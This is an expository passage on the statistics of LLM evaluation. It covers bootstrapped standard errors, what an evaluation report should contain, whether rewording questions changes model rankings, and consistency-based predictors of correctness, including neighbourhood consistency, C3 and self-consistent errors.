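Strict accuracy and PVAP have no simple formula for the standard error, but a tester can estimate it by *bootstrapping*, or drawing new samples from the data. The tester draws 30 concepts at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and keeps all 20 answers for each concept drawn. One sample might include sunk cost twice and leave out base rates. The tester recalculates the score for each of several thousand such samples and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

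*AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) uses this method with whole items as the unit. When several items test the same concept, the unit should be the concept. Drawing individual answers would make the model look too stable, because the same answer could appear twice in a variant set and be counted as agreeing with itself.

To compare two models, the tester should give them the same prompts and calculate the difference for each sample. If each model's score has a standard error of 4.2 points and the scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is 6.0. If the models find the same concepts hard and their concept averages correlate at 0.5, it falls to 4.2. Even then, one model would have to lead by about eight points for the tester to be reasonably sure it was better.

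Thirty concepts are also few for the usual statistical methods. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) objects to intervals based on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent values follow a bell curve, and gives a tool-use test with 20 questions as one example. The objection also applies to a plan with 600 prompts if, as here, it has only 30 independent units. Bootstrap intervals can also be too narrow with so few units, so small differences call for extra caution. Because every bootstrap sample keeps the same four domains, the interval doesn't cover how the model would do in a fifth.

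### What the report has to contain

A reader needs the following information to judge the result. The figures are constructed and fit the plan above.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and date | Exact version, temperature, reasoning setting and dates of the runs |
| Sample | 30 concepts, 4 domains, 120 items, 5 wordings each |
| Accuracy | 80%, standard error 4.2 points, calculated by concept |
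| Stability | 1 − PVAP of 0.68; 70% of items right in all five wordings |
| Repeated runs | Grades differ 4% of the time for the same wording and 10.4% for different wordings |
| Audit | Two people read all 480 rephrasings; 12 changed the meaning; scores with and without them |
| Results by concept | Sunk cost 17 of 20, base rates 12 of 20, and so on, with all answers published |

Miller also recommends printing the number of groups, which here are the concepts, next to the number of questions.

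Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which testers state what a higher score is supposed to mean. Under the simplest theory of capability, a score of 80% means that the model answers 80% of such questions correctly. Another theory, from educational testing, assumes that each skill is either mastered or not. A test-taker who has the required skills still answers incorrectly with probability *s*, and one who lacks them still guesses correctly with probability *g*. If *s* is 0.1 and *g* is 0.5, as it might be for yes-or-no questions, a score of 80% means that the model has the skills for 75% of the items, since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. Testers also state on the card which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed, and whether another plausible theory would lead to the same conclusion.

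### Whether rewording changes conclusions about models

Lunardi and colleagues found that rewording questions lowered most models' scores but left their ranking largely unchanged. They drew 1,000 samples, each with a random wording of every question, and compared accuracy on these samples with accuracy on the original wording. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored lower on the reworded questions, five scored about the same and one scored higher.

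These counts show the direction of the change but not its size, because with thousands of questions even a small drop puts a model in the "lower" group. The models averaged 54% on both the first and the last paraphrase. Their average on the original questions was about 59% if each benchmark counts equally, but 55% if each question does, so the typical drop could be anywhere from one to five points. Some of the drop may come from faulty paraphrases, since GPT-4o mini wrote them and the researchers had not yet checked them by hand.

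They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. Tau was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. But the models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, and rewording is unlikely to reverse the order of two models that are 30 points apart. A tau of 0.9 still allows 5% of pairs to swap, or about 28 of the 561 pairs among 34 models. The top five models were only about a point apart, and swaps among them would matter most to someone choosing between them. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

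Jo and Wilson treat rewording as a test of whether a conclusion is stable. A standard benchmark gives each question one wording, often from the same few writers, so there is no reason to expect the effects of wording to cancel out. They write a model's score on question *i* as

score = θᵢ + *s*(*x*ᵢ) + εᵢ,

where θᵢ is the model's true performance on the question, *s*(*x*ᵢ) is the effect of its wording and εᵢ is chance. With one wording per question, nobody can separate the first two terms. Averaging over many wordings helps, but only if the effects of those wordings average out to zero.

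In one study, seven small open models did eight tasks, with 20 variations of each question. Scores on the original wording differed from the average over the variations by up to 15 points, and were sometimes higher and sometimes lower. On a task about judging causes, a smaller Qwen model beat a larger Qwen model on the original wording but did worse on the variations, and the same happened with two Gemma models. The differences were mostly smaller for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, though they reached about eight points on a film recommendation task.

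Some variations also changed the order of the answer options, so not all of these differences come from wording. The task about causes had only 146 questions, so neither ranking of the models is certain to hold on new questions. The two studies are still compatible, because rewording rarely changes how a strong model ranks against a weak one but can change the ranking of models with similar scores.

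### Neighbourhood consistency

A stability score would be more useful if it predicted something that accuracy does not. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, tested whether consistency across related facts predicts which right answers survive misleading information. They collected 2,000 facts and wrote about eight related questions, or neighbours, for each. If *p* is the share of sampled answers to the main question that are right, and *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the shares for its *m* neighbours, the fact's score is

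*p* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*).

The researchers kept only facts that a model had answered correctly in all 30 samples, so the facts did not differ in accuracy or in agreement between repeated answers. They ranked these facts by neighbourhood score and compared the top 35% with the bottom 35%. In one test, the model first read responses, presented as coming from other AI agents, that gave a wrong answer or discussed a plausible alternative. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell.

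| Model | High neighbourhood score | Low neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7 | 28.3 |

The gap was about ten points for every model. In one case, a model always answered correctly that a railway in Waldo County, Maine, started in Belfast, but said no when asked whether Belfast is in Waldo County. After reading a text that placed another town in the county, it changed its answer to that town.

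Some of the neighbourhood score's predictive power may come from familiarity. Xu and colleagues had another model rate each fact's popularity and difficulty from 1 to 10. Facts with high neighbourhood scores had a median popularity of about 7, compared with about 4 for those with low scores, and were also rated easier. A model may retain a well-known fact because it saw that fact many times in training, whatever it knows about the neighbouring facts. Comparing equally popular facts would help test this.

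The score also measures whether the answers to the neighbours are right, so it is closer to accuracy on related questions than to consistency. Xu and colleagues tested only facts, but for a concept, the neighbours could be items about it in other domains. A tester could then check whether a model that answers the sunk-cost items correctly in all four domains is harder to talk out of a right answer.

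### Cross-contextual consistency

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tried to predict whether an answer is correct without using an answer key. They put an irrelevant sentence on the same topic in front of a question and measured how much the model's answers changed. For example, "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" came before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They sampled 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, then calculated

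C3 = 1 − *D*,

where *D* is the distance between the two sets of answers, scaled from 0 to 1.

The table compares C3 with three other predictors, averaged over 16 models. The figures are AUCs for telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Benchmark | C3 | Agreement of repeated answers | Agreement across paraphrases | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
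| FActScore (long factual texts) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
| MMLU statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

Stated confidence was little better than guessing. C3 had the highest AUC on every benchmark, but it beat repeating the question by only 0.015 to 0.079, and no method worked well on the statistics questions. C3 did not score best on all the other measures. Agreement across paraphrases did slightly worse than repetition on all six benchmarks. Wu and colleagues attribute this to paraphrases that change the question's meaning, which is plausible since a language model usually writes them.

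C3 can be high even when a model has no settled answer. A model that guesses evenly among four options with or without the added sentence has the same answer distribution both times, so *D* is 0 and C3 is 1. The comparison also omits a simple alternative predictor, the share of other models that answer the question correctly. If models are both less stable and less accurate on hard questions, much of C3's predictive power may come from question difficulty.

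### The confidently stable error

A consistency score cannot detect when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer *self-consistent* if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the original answer. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their total.

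Consistency is a weaker warning sign when more of a model's errors are stable. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and 90% of its right answers and half of its 200 wrong ones are stable. If a user accepts only stable answers, 720 of 820, or 88%, will be right, compared with 80% of all answers. If a better model gets 900 right, again with 90% of them stable, but all 100 of its errors are stable too, 810 of its 910 stable answers, or 89%, will be right. That is slightly worse than the 90% the user would get by accepting every answer.

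Tan and colleagues found the same problem in real models. A detector based on how much repeated answers vary in meaning had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones, largely because the researchers selected the self-consistent errors for their lack of variation. Probes also did worse on self-consistent errors. This result is more informative because probes use the model's activations and don't depend on variation between answers. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached 0.75 to 0.86 for self-consistent errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 for inconsistent ones.

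A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen's errors were self-consistent. Adding a probe on a second model's activations raised the AUC for self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. But many models may share some misconceptions. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of statistics questions on which the 16 models, on average, did badly but had high C3 scores, although the models may have given different wrong answers.

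Tan and colleagues repeated the same wording, so rewording might change some of these wrong answers. It would not reveal the error in a model that always subtracts money already spent. To catch that error without knowing the right answers, a tester would need another source of evidence, such as a person or model that does not share the misconception.
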